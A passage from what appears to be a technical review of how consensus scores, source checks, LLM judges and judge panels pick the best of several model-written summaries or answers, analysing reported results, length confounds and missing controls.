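Here H is the set of candidates, R is the set of pseudo-references, |R| is their number and u(h, y) is the similarity between two texts. This can be word overlap, a trained metric or an LLM judge's verdict. Many systems use the same summaries as candidates and pseudo-references, so the winner is the medoid, the candidate most similar on average to the others.

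For example, a town announces that a bridge will close for repairs on 3 May and reopen on 10 June, with a detour along Mill Road. Three candidates summarize the notice:

- A gives the repairs, the closing date and the reopening date.
- B gives the same three facts and the detour.
- C gives the repairs and the closing date, but puts the reopening on 10 July.

Similarity is twice the number of shared facts divided by the total number of facts in both summaries. A and B share three facts, so their similarity is (2 × 3)/(3 + 4) = 6/7, or about 0.86.

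| | A | B | C | Average with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.86 | – | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.57 | – | 0.62 |

The selector chooses A. It correctly ranks the summary with the wrong date last, but it also passes over B, the best summary, because no other candidate mentions the detour. Agreement penalises any detail that only one candidate includes, whether or not the detail is correct.

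Now suppose B also gives 10 July. B then shares three facts with C and only two with A, so the averages become 0.62 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.76 for C. The selector chooses C and ranks A last, although only A has the correct date.

Comparing every pair is slow when the pool is large. A pool of 64 candidates requires 4,032 comparisons if the measure has to run in both directions. Jinnai and Ariu save time by first comparing all the candidates with a few pseudo-references, discarding the lower-scoring half, and repeating with more pseudo-references. In machine translation, their method was roughly four to eight times faster than comparing every pair, with little loss of quality.

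Jinnai and Ariu also tested the method on SAMSum and XSum, using summaries from BART, an older language model. With a limited number of comparisons, it picked the same summary as the full method much more often than using a smaller pool did, but the quality of the chosen summaries barely improved. They suspect that many of the top candidates are about equally good. An approximate consensus may therefore be enough for summaries.

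One of Jinnai and Ariu's comparison methods even beat the full calculation on XSum. It first narrowed the pool by word overlap, then applied a more sophisticated similarity measure. They attribute the result to the resemblance between word overlap and ROUGE-L, the measure they used for grading. A selector may therefore get a higher grade because it uses a similar measure, not because it finds summaries people would prefer.

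### When agreement tracks truth

In the bridge example, consensus rejects a wrong date that appears once and selects one that appears twice. Whether agreement is useful depends on whether the errors scatter or coincide. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, turn this into a threshold. Suppose a share p of a model's answers is correct, and no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of the errors. The most common wrong answer then has a share of at most

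(1 − p) / L ≤ 1 / L

Any answer with a share above 1/L must therefore be correct. If the wrong reopening dates were spread evenly over three possibilities, a date appearing in more than a third of a very large pool would be right. L would be 1 if every error were the same wrong date, and then even unanimous agreement would not prove a date correct.

Khanbayov and Kurban estimated L for three models that answered questions about charts, with each chart drawn in eight styles. Where the most common answer was wrong, each model's median L was between 1.33 and 1.50. At the median L, agreement would have to exceed 67 to 75% to rule out an error, and the threshold would be higher for the half of cases with lower L. These figures may not carry over to summaries, which contain many facts instead of one short answer. Measuring L also requires correct answers, so a pipeline without labels would need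 an estimate from other data.

Candidates from different models help only if the models make different mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a numerical example.

The 2026 paper considers two readers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker reader shares all of the better reader's errors, this rises to 5%, although neither reader has become less accurate. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer, because no measure of agreement can detect them.

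Shared errors can count in a candidate's favour. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses consensus among classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The consensus is wrong only where at least half the classifiers share an error. Scoring a classifier by its disagreement with the consensus penalises it for its private errors but subtracts the errors it shares with the majority from that penalty. C wins this way in the second bridge example. According to *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), if models depend on the same flawed internal representation of the input, no statistic computed from their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. A selector then needs other evidence, such as the source document.

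Varied pseudo-references reduce the problem but do not remove it, because averaging cancels only the errors they do not share, as with a panel of judges. *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) splits the error in consensus scores into bias and diversity, and attributes the benefit of more samples to greater diversity.

### Combining consensus with a check against the source

*Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) presents ConSUM, a selector that combines agreement with a source check. For each document, a model writes 16 candidates and 64 separate pseudo-references. The consensus score uses MENLI, a metric based on whether one text supports or contradicts another. The source check uses FENICE or FIZZ, both of which break a summary into small claims and compare them with the document. ConSUM puts the two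 scores on a common scale and gives consensus 75% of the weight.

The table shows results on CNN/DailyMail, averaged over three older summarization models that sampled their candidates at random. MENLI entailment measures how much the chosen summary and the human reference support each other, and FIZZ measures the chosen summary's consistency with the source. The oracle row gives the best possible score on each measure separately.

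| Selector | ROUGE-1 | MENLI entailment | FIZZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 39.96 | 4.46 | 39.36 |
| FENICE alone | 40.52 | 5.96 | 55.83 |
| Consensus alone | 40.36 | 11.29 | 47.26 |
| Consensus with FENICE | 40.60 | 10.44 | 52.44 |
| Oracle | 51.85 | 23.82 | 84.22 |

Each selector did best on the measure most like its own. Consensus, which uses MENLI, led on MENLI entailment, and FENICE led on FIZZ, which works in a similar way. The combination came a close second on both, which makes it a reasonable compromise for a developer who doesn't know which measure to trust. On ROUGE-1, which neither component uses, it gained only 0.64 points. If the unselected summary counts as a random choice, the combination recovered 5% on ROUGE-1, compared with 31% on MENLI entailment and 29% on FIZZ.

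Consensus alone did not reliably improve consistency with the source. When Llama-3, a more recent language model, wrote the candidates, FIZZ scores fell from 24.98 to 24.73 on CNN/DailyMail and from 22.11 to 21.42 on XSum. Adding FENICE to the selector raised them to 28.50 and 24.35. The measures could also conflict. On XSum, with candidates from a beam search designed for variety, the combined selector chose summaries that contradicted the reference less, but ROUGE-L fell from 34.64 to 30.23.

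Human ratings showed smaller differences. For 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, three crowdworkers per article rated summaries from 1 to 5. Factuality averaged 4.79 without selection, 4.74 with consensus alone and 4.87 with consensus and FENICE. Informativeness rose from 4.19 without selection to 4.31 with consensus alone and 4.30 with both. Differences of about 0.1 could easily be noise in a sample this small. Soetedjo and colleagues report strong agreement among the raters, with a correlation of 0.703, but they used only the two raters who agreed most on each article, which inflates the figure.

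Their preliminary tests also suggest that over-optimization can affect summaries. When the same texts served as candidates and pseudo-references, scores for overall quality peaked at 8 candidates on CNN/DailyMail and 16 on XSum, then gradually declined. Factuality kept improving on CNN/DailyMail but fell beyond 32 candidates on XSum. Adding separate pseudo-references while keeping 16 candidates generally improved factuality, so a developer with extra computing time may do better to add pseudo-references than candidates.

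ConSUM's settings depend partly on reference labels. Soetedjo and colleagues chose the 75% weight after comparing five options on measures that included ROUGE and MENLI against human references. With FENICE on XSum, a weight of 25% did slightly better. Both datasets are English news, so the best weight for other material is unknown.

### Silver references from a panel of models

Consensus can also produce substitute references for choosing a pipeline's settings. Pratapa and Mitamura (2025), in *Estimating Optimal Context Length for Hybrid Retrieval-augmented Multi-document Summarization*, call these silver references. They used SummHay, a dataset of 92 tasks that each ask for a summary of about 100 documents. A search tool can pass only the most relevant documents to the summarizer, but the developer must decide how much text to include. Too little leaves out important facts, and too much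 can distract the model.

Pratapa and Mitamura took a quarter of the tasks and had five language models write three summaries for each. From each set of fifteen, they used consensus selection to keep the three that agreed best with the rest, using a metric that estimates how many facts two summaries share. These three served as silver references. They then ran the summarizer on 8,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, in steps of 8,000, compared its output with the silver references, and chose the shortest input length that scored within one standard deviation of the best.

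The result was graded against SummHay's own references with the same fact-overlap metric. Across 24 combinations of summarizer and search tool, using the chosen length always scored higher than giving the model the full input. For Qwen-2.5 72B with the smaller search tool, the score rose from 32.5 to 36.3. For 20 of these combinations, there were alternative lengths based on published tests of long-input models. The method beat every alternative in 12 cases, tied with the best one in one case, and lost to at least one alternative in the other seven cases.

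The panel may have been unnecessary. Silver references from Qwen-2.5 72B alone led to better scores than the panel's for seven summarizers, worse for three and the same for seven. Qwen's references worked best of any single model's, even though Qwen agreed least with the panel. Consensus selected its summaries least often, for 33 of 276 places, compared with 79 for Llama-3.3 70B's.

Such mistakes did limited damage because the silver references only had to identify a good input length, and different references often led to the same one. A sample of about nine tasks worked roughly as well as the full dataset. Mistakes matter more when choosing a summary for each document, since every wrong choice reaches a reader. The grading is also limited because SummHay was built with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, starting with the points a summary should contain and then generating documents around them. The results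 therefore show that silver references can replace SummHay's references for setting the input length, but not that they match what a person would write about real documents.

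## Tests against references: several models write and a model picks

SummScore and consensus selection measure how closely texts resemble one another. An LLM judge can instead read the source document and the candidate summaries, then pick the best one. Fang and colleagues tested this on long documents, with several models writing summaries and one or more of them choosing, and reported scores up to three times those of single models. Most of that gain probably comes from the length of the texts they compared. Their side experiments are better evidence of what the judge itself contributes.

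### From chunks to a final summary

The pipeline cuts a document into chunks of about 4,000 characters. Each generator summarizes every chunk in around 160 words, and a judge picks one summary per chunk. The pipeline then joins the chosen summaries, cuts the joined text into chunks, and repeats the summarizing and judging once.

In the centralized version, one of the generators also serves as the judge. Its prompt contains the original text and the candidates, labelled agent_1, agent_2 and so on to hide which model wrote each one. The judge replies with the label of the best summary and its confidence in the choice, from 0 to 10. A pipeline limited to one round returns that summary regardless of confidence. With more rounds available, it stops only if the confidence reaches a set threshold. Otherwise the generators receive the text again, with the previous round's summaries and an instruction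 to write a better one. The judge then chooses among the new versions, so extra rounds involve rewriting as well as selection.

In the decentralized version, every generator votes for the best summary and may vote for its own. A summary needs more than half the votes to win. If none gets a majority, the one-round pipeline uses the tie-breaker's summary. The multi-round pipeline starts another round and uses the tie-breaker's summary only if the last round also ends without a majority.

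The main experiments used two generators, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, with GPT-3.5 as both central judge and tie-breaker. One vote out of two is not more than half, so only a unanimous vote counts:

| GPT-3.5 votes for | GPT-4o mini votes for | Summary returned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's | GPT-3.5's | GPT-3.5's |
| GPT-3.5's | GPT-4o mini's | GPT-3.5's |
| GPT-4o mini's | GPT-3.5's | GPT-3.5's |
| GPT-4o mini's | GPT-4o mini's | GPT-4o mini's |

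GPT-4o mini's summary wins only if both models vote for it. If both voted by coin flip, GPT-3.5's summary would win 75% of the time, and if each always voted for its own, GPT-3.5's would win every time. Compared with letting GPT-3.5 decide alone, adding the second vote can change the result only by replacing GPT-4o mini's summary with GPT-3.5's. The rule is cautious about departing from a default, like requiring a clear lead before switching. It makes sense if GPT-3.5 is usually the better writer, which Fang and colleagues did not establish beforehand.

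### Scores and costs

The test documents were 1,288 scientific papers from arXiv, with their abstracts as references, and 973 US government reports from the GovReport dataset, with human-written summaries. Fang and colleagues count an average of 5,950 words per paper and 7,379 per report. GPT-4o could have read documents of that length whole, although they say such articles typically run to tens of thousands of words and exceed most models' input limits.

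The table gives the main results on a scale from 0 to 1. The pipeline rows use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

| | arXiv ROUGE-1 | arXiv BLEU-1 | GovReport ROUGE-1 | GovReport ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B alone | 0.180 | 0.084 | 0.403 | 0.177 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.193 | 0.093 | 0.390 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.217 | 0.108 | 0.384 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.165 | 0.073 | 0.372 | 0.155 |
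| Centralized, one round | 0.333 | 0.219 | 0.479 | 0.197 |
| Decentralized, one round | 0.339 | 0.224 | 0.468 | 0.190 |
| Centralized, up to three rounds | 0.329 | 0.217 | 0.468 | 0.189 |
| Decentralized, up to three rounds | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.180 |

Fang and colleagues report average improvements of 73% for the centralized version and 70% for the decentralized one. The threefold gain is the best pipeline's improvement on arXiv over GPT-4o, the lowest-scoring single model. It is measured in BLEU-1, which counts matching single words. The pipeline's ROUGE-1 is 56% higher than that of GPT-4o mini, the best single model on arXiv. On GovReport, the pipeline beats the best single model by 19% on ROUGE-1 and 11% on ROUGE-L.

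GPT-4o, the most capable of the four single models, has the lowest ROUGE-1 on both datasets, below a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. This suggests the scores depend heavily on something other than the quality of the summaries.

The centralized pipeline used 84 million tokens with one round and 236 million with up to three. The decentralized pipeline used 141 million with one round and 409 million with up to three. If these totals cover both datasets, usage ranged from about 37,000 to 181,000 tokens per document. The centralized pipeline with one round scored better than the decentralized pipeline with up to three on all eight measures Fang and colleagues report, using about a fifth as many tokens.

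### How length distorts the comparison

The single models seem to have skipped the second stage, because Fang and colleagues describe each baseline summary as one model's chunk summaries joined together. At about six characters per word, including spaces, an average arXiv paper fills nine chunks. Nine summaries of 160 words make a text of about 1,440 words, while the abstracts used as references average 164. Even if that text contained every word of the abstract, its precision would be only 0.11 and its F1 0.20. The reported ROUGE scores must be F1 or something close to it, because such a long text would have high recall.

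The length of the pipeline's output is less certain. Its final prompt asks for about 160 words, but a summary that short can match at most 160 of the 571 words in an average GovReport reference. That limits ROUGE-1 to about 0.44, and the pipeline reached 0.479. The second stage probably also produced several summaries and joined them. Nine chunk summaries would fill two to three new chunks, giving an output of up to 480 words. In one of the pairs that Fang and colleagues later showed to human raters, both texts summarize a list of references instead of a whole paper, which supports this explanation.

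The table compares these original estimates with the one-round scores. The highest possible ROUGE-1 is the score that would result if all the shorter text's words appeared in the longer one and every document had the average length.

| Text | Estimated words | Highest possible ROUGE-1 | Reported ROUGE-1 | Reported BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, single models | 1,440 | 0.20 | 0.165 to 0.217 | 0.073 to 0.108 |
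| arXiv, pipeline | 480 | 0.51 | 0.333 to 0.339 | 0.219 to 0.224 |
| arXiv, pipeline given only 1,500 words | 160 | 0.99 | 0.369 to 0.379 | 0.305 to 0.309 |
| GovReport, single models | 1,800 | 0.48 | 0.372 to 0.403 | 0.211 to 0.242 |
| GovReport, pipeline | 480 | 0.91 | 0.468 to 0.479 | 0.477 to 0.485 |

On arXiv, the single models' scores are already about as high as they can be for texts of the estimated length. GPT-4o mini's 0.217 is slightly above that limit, so its texts must often have been shorter than estimated. Short papers produce fewer chunks, and models do not always write the full 160 words.

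Shortening alone, without a second generator or a judge, could produce a gain of the size reported. Suppose a 1,440-word text contains 80% of the words in a 164-word abstract, which gives it a precision of 0.09 and an F1 of 0.16. If cutting the text to 480 words reduced that coverage to 60%, precision would rise to 0.21 and F1 to 0.31. The coverage figures are invented, but the resulting scores are close to the real ones.

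For the third row, the pipeline received only the first 1,500 words of each paper, which is roughly the introduction and about a quarter of an average paper. Scores still rose. Fang and colleagues conclude that short texts are easier to summarize. Introductions may also resemble abstracts more than the rest of a paper does. But output length may also have raised the scores. The 1,500 words fill only three chunks, whose joined summaries fit into a single chunk, so the final output would be about 160 words, almost exactly the length of an average abstract. BLEU-1, which is most sensitive to excess words, rose much more than ROUGE-1, which is consistent with this explanation.

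The difference between the two datasets also fits this explanation. The joined baseline is about nine times as long as the reference on arXiv but only three times as long on GovReport, where the pipeline's advantage is much smaller.

### The missing controls

Unlike its baselines, the pipeline summarizes twice, uses a second generator, and uses a judge. To separate the effects of these differences, Fang and colleagues would have needed to run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini individually through both stages, then choose at random between their summaries. The judge's recovery can't be calculated without a random choice or an oracle. Running one model alone would have cost about a third as much as the cheapest pipeline, in which two generators and a judge read every chunk.

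Other studies provide partial substitutes. In *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization*, Shen and Guo (2026) asked single models to summarize whole arXiv papers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.335 on ROUGE-1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.362, compared with 0.333 to 0.339 for the one-round pipelines. Their ROUGE-L scores, 0.177 and 0.179, are close to the pipelines' 0.173 and 0.180. A single call to one model can therefore reach the pipelines' level without any selection. However, these were different models tested on a different sample of 300 papers, so we can't infer what GPT-3.5 would have scored.

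On GovReport, single calls look worse than the pipeline. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), single prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 0.314, 0.408 and 0.415 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.479 for the pipeline. Length could again explain the gap, this time because the single-prompt summaries were too short. If a model wrote 200 words, its ROUGE-1 against a 571-word reference could not exceed 0.52 even if every word matched. A fair test would give the single model the same two stages and target length as the pipeline.

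Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to including the random-choice control in *Multi2*. They summarized groups of related documents with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, varying the prompt to produce two to six candidates. In one version of their system, a judge reads the candidates and the source documents, explains its reasoning and then picks the best one. Their baseline is a summary GPT-4o wrote from one randomly chosen prompt.

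To grade the results, GPT-4o broke each reference into small standalone facts and checked which of them the summary contained. On 600 sets of news articles from the MultiNews dataset, the baseline covered 47.1% of the facts. Selection raised this to between 47.4% and 48.3%, depending on the number of candidates. On OpenASP, where each summary has to cover one aspect of the documents, coverage rose from 42.4% to at most 45.0%. These gains are far smaller than the doubling or tripling that Fang and colleagues report.

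### Does a better model choose better?

Fang and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping the same two generators. In the decentralized version, this changed the tie-breaker too. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores after one round.

| Judge or tie-breaker | arXiv, centralized | arXiv, decentralized | GovReport, centralized | GovReport, decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.479 | 0.468 |
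| GPT-4o mini | 0.330 | 0.326 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| GPT-4o | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.461 | 0.456 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, did best in every column. On arXiv, the choice of judge changed the score by at most 0.014, about a tenth of the gap between the pipeline and the single models. The judge is therefore unlikely to explain most differences between pipelines on that dataset. This comparison doesn't measure the total value of selection, because all three judges could have been much better than chance. On GovReport, the choice of judge mattered more, changing the score by up to 0.040 in the centralized version and 0.030 in the decentralized one.

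The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o wrote no summaries in these runs and so could not serve as the tie-breaker. For the decentralized column, Fang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o choose among the summaries left at the end of a run that used GPT-3.5 as the tie-breaker.

GPT-3.5's advantage may come from the summaries it writes rather than from its judgement. When it is the tie-breaker, the voting rule selects more of its summaries by design. As a central judge, it may also favour its own writing. On GovReport, GPT-3.5 alone scored higher than GPT-4o mini alone on ROUGE-L (0.178 vs 0.156) and BLEU-4 (0.084 vs 0.058). The pipeline's scores on both measures also rose when GPT-3.5 was the tie-breaker or central judge. The simplest explanation is that more of its summaries were selected and their wording was closer to the references. Counting how often each generator won would help to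 test this, but Fang and colleagues give the winners only for the ten pairs in their human check.

On arXiv, changing a generator affected scores more than changing the judge did. With GPT-4o mini as judge and tie-breaker, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o as the other generator lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.330 to 0.306 in the centralized version and from 0.326 to 0.305 in the decentralized one. Fang and colleagues suggest that pairs including GPT-3.5 did better because it is a larger model than GPT-4o mini. That doesn't explain why replacing it with GPT-4o lowered the score. They also report that every pair improved on the single models "across the board", but GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini had a BLEU-4 of 0.022 to 0.023, while GPT-3.5 alone had 0.026.

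### A third model and more rounds

Adding GPT-4o as a third generator, with GPT-3.5 still judging, did not help either. On arXiv, one-round ROUGE-1 fell from 0.333 to 0.329 in the centralized version and from 0.339 to 0.309 in the decentralized one. On GovReport, it fell from 0.479 to 0.460 in the centralized version and from 0.468 to 0.451 in the decentralized one.

Fang and colleagues think a third model may add noise and redundancy to the intermediate summaries, or mix writing styles in a way that lowers word overlap. GPT-4o's summaries may also have matched the references less well. Adding a weaker generator lowers the average quality of the candidates, and the judge has to avoid the new summaries often enough to compensate. With three voters, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini can also outvote GPT-3.5, whose summary no longer wins every split. This could explain why, on arXiv, the decentralized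 version lost more than the centralized version, which kept GPT-3.5 as its judge throughout.

These results do not show that two candidates are better than three. A cleaner test would draw a third candidate from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o mini, which would keep the pool's average quality about the same. Fang and colleagues tried something similar by giving each generator two prompts, one emphasizing coherence and the other precision about key facts. The centralized one-round pipeline then scored 0.355 on arXiv, up from 0.333, but they ran this test on only 15 documents per dataset, so the difference could easily come from which papers were in the sample.

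Extra rounds usually lowered the scores. Fang and colleagues suggest that a model performs about equally well each time it summarizes the same text, so another attempt helps only if it is unusually good and the judge picks it. This explains why extra rounds didn't raise the scores, but not why they lowered them.

The stopping rule may explain why the arXiv score dropped from 0.339 to 0.313 with more rounds. In the decentralized version, a split first-round vote selects GPT-3.5's original summary if there is only one round, but triggers a rewrite if there are more. The two settings otherwise treat a first-round vote the same way, so the drop suggests that the rewritten summaries matched the abstracts less well than GPT-3.5's first attempts. The rewrites might contain more detail after the generators have read each other's work, which would lower their F1 scores. When GPT-4o mini was the tie-breaker,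 extra rounds raised ROUGE-1 on GovReport slightly, from 0.438 to 0.445, so some of the loss may come from giving up GPT-3.5's summaries in particular.

Low confidence or a split vote may still identify difficult documents. Fang and colleagues did not report separate scores for the documents that triggered another round, so their averages do not show whether these signals were useful but the rewriting was harmful, or whether neither worked.

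### What the human check can support

To compare their results with human preferences, Fang and colleagues used the first ten pairs of arXiv summaries that reached the final vote in the decentralized one-round pipeline. Each pair had one summary by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4o mini. Seven raters, drawn from the paper's authors and their close associates, scored both summaries for coherence, conciseness and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 420 ratings. They did not know which model had written which summary, and the order was random.

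The raters also did not see the source papers, which Fang and colleagues considered too long and technical. They therefore could not tell whether a summary was accurate or left out the main result, and the study dropped relevance as a criterion. The pipeline's judges did have a source text in their prompt, so the raters and the models were not making the same judgment.

Fang and colleagues averaged the ratings and counted the higher-scoring summary as the human choice, with ties going to GPT-3.5. They compared the human choices with the pipeline's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.6 for conciseness, 0.2 for coherence and 0.1 for fluency.

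A kappa of 0.6 here means the human and pipeline choices matched on eight pairs out of ten. Coin flips would match at least that often about 5% of the time, before allowing for the choice among three criteria. Two of the eight matches were ties in the human ratings that went to GPT-3.5 by default. If those ties had gone to GPT-4o mini, only six pairs would match and kappa would be 0.2.

The raters preferred GPT-4o mini's summary in seven of the ten pairs when all three criteria were averaged. The pipeline chose each model five times, although Fang and colleagues say its preferences align with the raters'. It agreed with the raters' overall preference on six pairs, while always choosing GPT-4o mini would have agreed on seven. Ten pairs are too few to show that the pipeline did worse than this rule, but they provide no evidence that it did better. The raters' preference for GPT-4o mini also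 contrasts with the ROUGE results, where the best settings used GPT-3.5 as the judge or default.

### Successors with newer models

Later work has tended to cite these results rather than repeat the experiments. Wang and colleagues compare their method with Fang and colleagues' pipeline on GovReport, listing the pipeline's ROUGE-1 as 47.90 and its ROUGE-L as 19.70 and leaving ROUGE-2 blank. Both scores are exactly the original ones multiplied by 100, so they evidently copied the figures rather than rerunning the pipeline.

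Their own system, SummQ, combines selection with several other steps. Three copies of GPT-4o each draft a summary. One agent merges the drafts, another picks the best individual draft, and the three writers vote between these two versions. Other agents then look for errors and write a 30-question quiz, which an examinee must answer from the summary alone. Feedback from these agents guides up to two further versions.

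On GovReport, SummQ scored 0.487 on ROUGE-1 with one agent in each role and 0.528 with three. On MENSA, a dataset of film scripts, the score rose from 0.393 with one agent per role to 0.416 with three and 0.425 with five. More agents helped here, unlike in Fang and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the extra writers were all GPT-4o and did not lower the average quality of the drafts. The additional agents also merged, reviewed and quizzed, so the gains can't be credited to extra writers alone. Tripling only the summary writers on MENSA raised the score to 0.407, though that gain also includes the effect of merging their drafts.

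Length also accounted for much of people's preference for SummQ. Five PhD students compared its summaries of 20 research papers with those from single models. They preferred SummQ to GPT-4o 88% of the time and to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 82% of the time. After Wang and colleagues shortened SummQ's summaries, these figures fell to 65% and 60%.

Shen and Guo use a model to decide whether to keep each revision of a summary. An "expert" agent asks up to five questions about the content, and an "editor" asks up to four about errors. After each revision, an evaluator sees the old and new summaries in random order and keeps the one it considers better. With DeepSeek-R1, this method had a higher ROUGE-1 score than a single call on both arXiv papers (0.389 vs. 0.362) and medical papers from PubMed (0.373 vs. 0.354). With Llama 3.1 70B, it scored higher than a single call on arXiv (0.389 vs.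 0.335) but lower on PubMed (0.368 vs. 0.396).

The evaluator did not reliably prevent losses in accuracy either. FactCC, which checks a summary's consistency with its source, scored Llama's directly written arXiv summaries at 61.0 and the revised ones at 50.7. Shen and Guo suspect that Llama's poor results came from running the 70B model at reduced numerical precision. They count a revision as useful when the evaluator prefers it, and report several useful revisions per document. The lower scores show that a judge can approve a series of changes and the final summary can still be no better than one written in a single call.

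Merging candidates has produced larger measured gains than selecting one. In Cao and colleagues' tests on MultiNews, GPT-4o mini covered up to 54.6% of the reference facts when it merged the candidates with access to the source documents, and up to 51.7% when it saw only the candidates. The best result from selection was 48.3%. The benefits levelled off at five or six candidates. However, the merged summaries were longer, and the measure counts reference facts without penalizing extra text, so length favours the more elaborate system. Length also favoured the more elaborate system in Fang and colleagues' comparison, but there it was because long baselines were penalized.

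## Tests on other tasks: panels of judges and judged agreement

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the pipeline and its baselines differed in length and number of stages, so the judge's contribution was unclear. Researchers have run cleaner tests on factual questions, mathematics and general instructions, giving several selectors the same candidates. Many of these questions have answers that a program can check, so length and wording affect the grade less. But almost none of these tests use summaries, so they are better evidence of which selectors work best than of how much selection would improve a summary.

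### A panel in which every model judges every answer

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested a panel called LLM-PeerReview in *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!*. Four small language models each answer a question once, then each scores all four answers, including its own. The panel returns the answer with the highest combined score.

Each judge sees three answers at a time. If the shuffled order is A, B, C, D, the judge scores the triples ABC, BCD, CDA and DAB, then each triple in reverse order. Each answer gets six scores and appears twice in each position, so a judge that favours whatever it reads first gives every answer the same advantage. The judge's final score for an answer is the average of the six.

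The default version then averages across judges. A weighted version estimates each judge's reliability with a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. For each judge, the method builds a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each score to answers of each true quality. The true quality is unknown, so the method alternates between two steps. One step estimates each answer's quality from the scores, using the current matrices to decide how much weight each judge's score gets. The other updates the matrices as if those estimates were correct. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

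In an original example, three judges rate 16 answers as good or poor. Judges A and B always agree, calling eight answers good and eight poor. Judge C calls half of each group good. The method starts by treating the share of "good" votes as the probability that an answer is good, so an answer that only C calls poor starts at 67%. Under these probabilities, A and B recognize a good answer 83% of the time and C does so 67% of the time. Applying those rates raises that answer's probability to 93%. The next update puts A and B at 95% and C at 53%, barely better than chance, and C's votes soon have almost no effect.

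The numbers would be the same if judges A and B both rewarded long answers and only C checked facts. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent, so it treats agreement as accuracy. When several judges share a bias, the method can give that bias more weight than a plain average would.

### What the panel gained

Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B as both generators and judges. TriviaQA contains factual questions, and GSM8K and MATH contain school and competition mathematics, with 400 problems from each. AlpacaEval has 805 varied instructions that have no single right answer, so GPT-4o-mini decided whether each response was better than the dataset's reference response.

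They compared the panel with two kinds of selector that use no judge. Agent-Forest is a consensus selector that uses BLEU to measure agreement. *Smoothie* (Guha, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represents each answer as a list of numbers and estimates a model's quality from how far its answers lie from those of other models. Smoothie-Global uses the best-rated model for a whole dataset, while Smoothie-Local picks a model for each question based on similar questions.

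The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for AlpacaEval, of responses that beat the reference.

| Selector | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MATH | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.4 | 81.2 | 52.2 | 15.2 | 54.2 |
| Always Qwen2.5 | 62.5 | 91.5 | 69.3 | 27.6 | 62.7 |
| Agent-Forest | 70.5 | 86.8 | 61.0 | 22.1 | 60.1 |
| Smoothie-Local | 73.6 | 85.5 | 61.8 | 18.3 | 59.8 |
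| Smoothie-Global | 63.0 | 91.5 | 59.8 | 27.6 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2 as only judge | 74.2 | 88.8 | 61.7 | 23.7 | 62.1 |
| Llama as only judge | 76.5 | 90.8 | 68.8 | 29.6 | 66.4 |
| Panel, averaged | 76.9 | 92.7 | 69.5 | 30.4 | 67.4 |
| Panel, weighted | 77.0 | 93.0 | 71.0 | 30.2 | 67.8 |

The averaged panel beat Qwen2.5, the best single model overall, by 4.7 points. About three-quarters of that lead comes from TriviaQA, where Qwen2.5 was the weakest of the four models. A developer who knew the best model for each dataset would have used Llama for TriviaQA and Qwen2.5 for the rest, averaging 65.9. The panel beats that average by only 1.5 points, or 1.9 with weights. On MATH, the averaged panel's lead over Qwen2.5 is about one problem in 400. Much of the panel's value therefore comes from selecting the right model for each kind of question without labels. Chen and colleagues do not report how often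 at least one of the four answers was right, which is the oracle score needed to calculate recovery.

One judge can achieve most of the gain. As the only judge, Llama averaged 66.4, Qwen2.5 65.5, Mistral 64.7 and Qwen2 62.1. A pipeline with four generators and Qwen2 as the judge would therefore have done worse than Qwen2.5 answering on its own. Llama was the best judge but not the best writer, as its own answers averaged only 53.5. Without labels, a developer has little way of knowing whether a judge is more like Llama or Qwen2, and a panel limits the harm from a bad choice. Going from one judge to two and from two to four helped, but a fifth, weaker judge added little.

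The scoring format mattered more than the number of judges. Judges that scored one answer at a time averaged 55.7 to 58.4 individually, not far above random choice. On a sample of 200 questions per dataset, the whole panel averaged 59.7 with this format and 66.8 with flipped triples, which took about four times as much computing. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the removal of bias, but flipped triples also let a judge compare answers, and they replace one coarse score with an average of six. The scale for the two mathematics datasets had only three levels, so a judge that scored each of four answers once had to give at least two of them the same score. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Whatever explains the gain, a judge that scores candidates in isolation may not be worth running.

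The panel's lead was larger with four models of about 14 billion parameters. That test covered only TriviaQA and AlpacaEval, on which the panel averaged 61.9, compared with 54.0 for the best single model and 46.9 for random choice.

### How similar models mislead a selector

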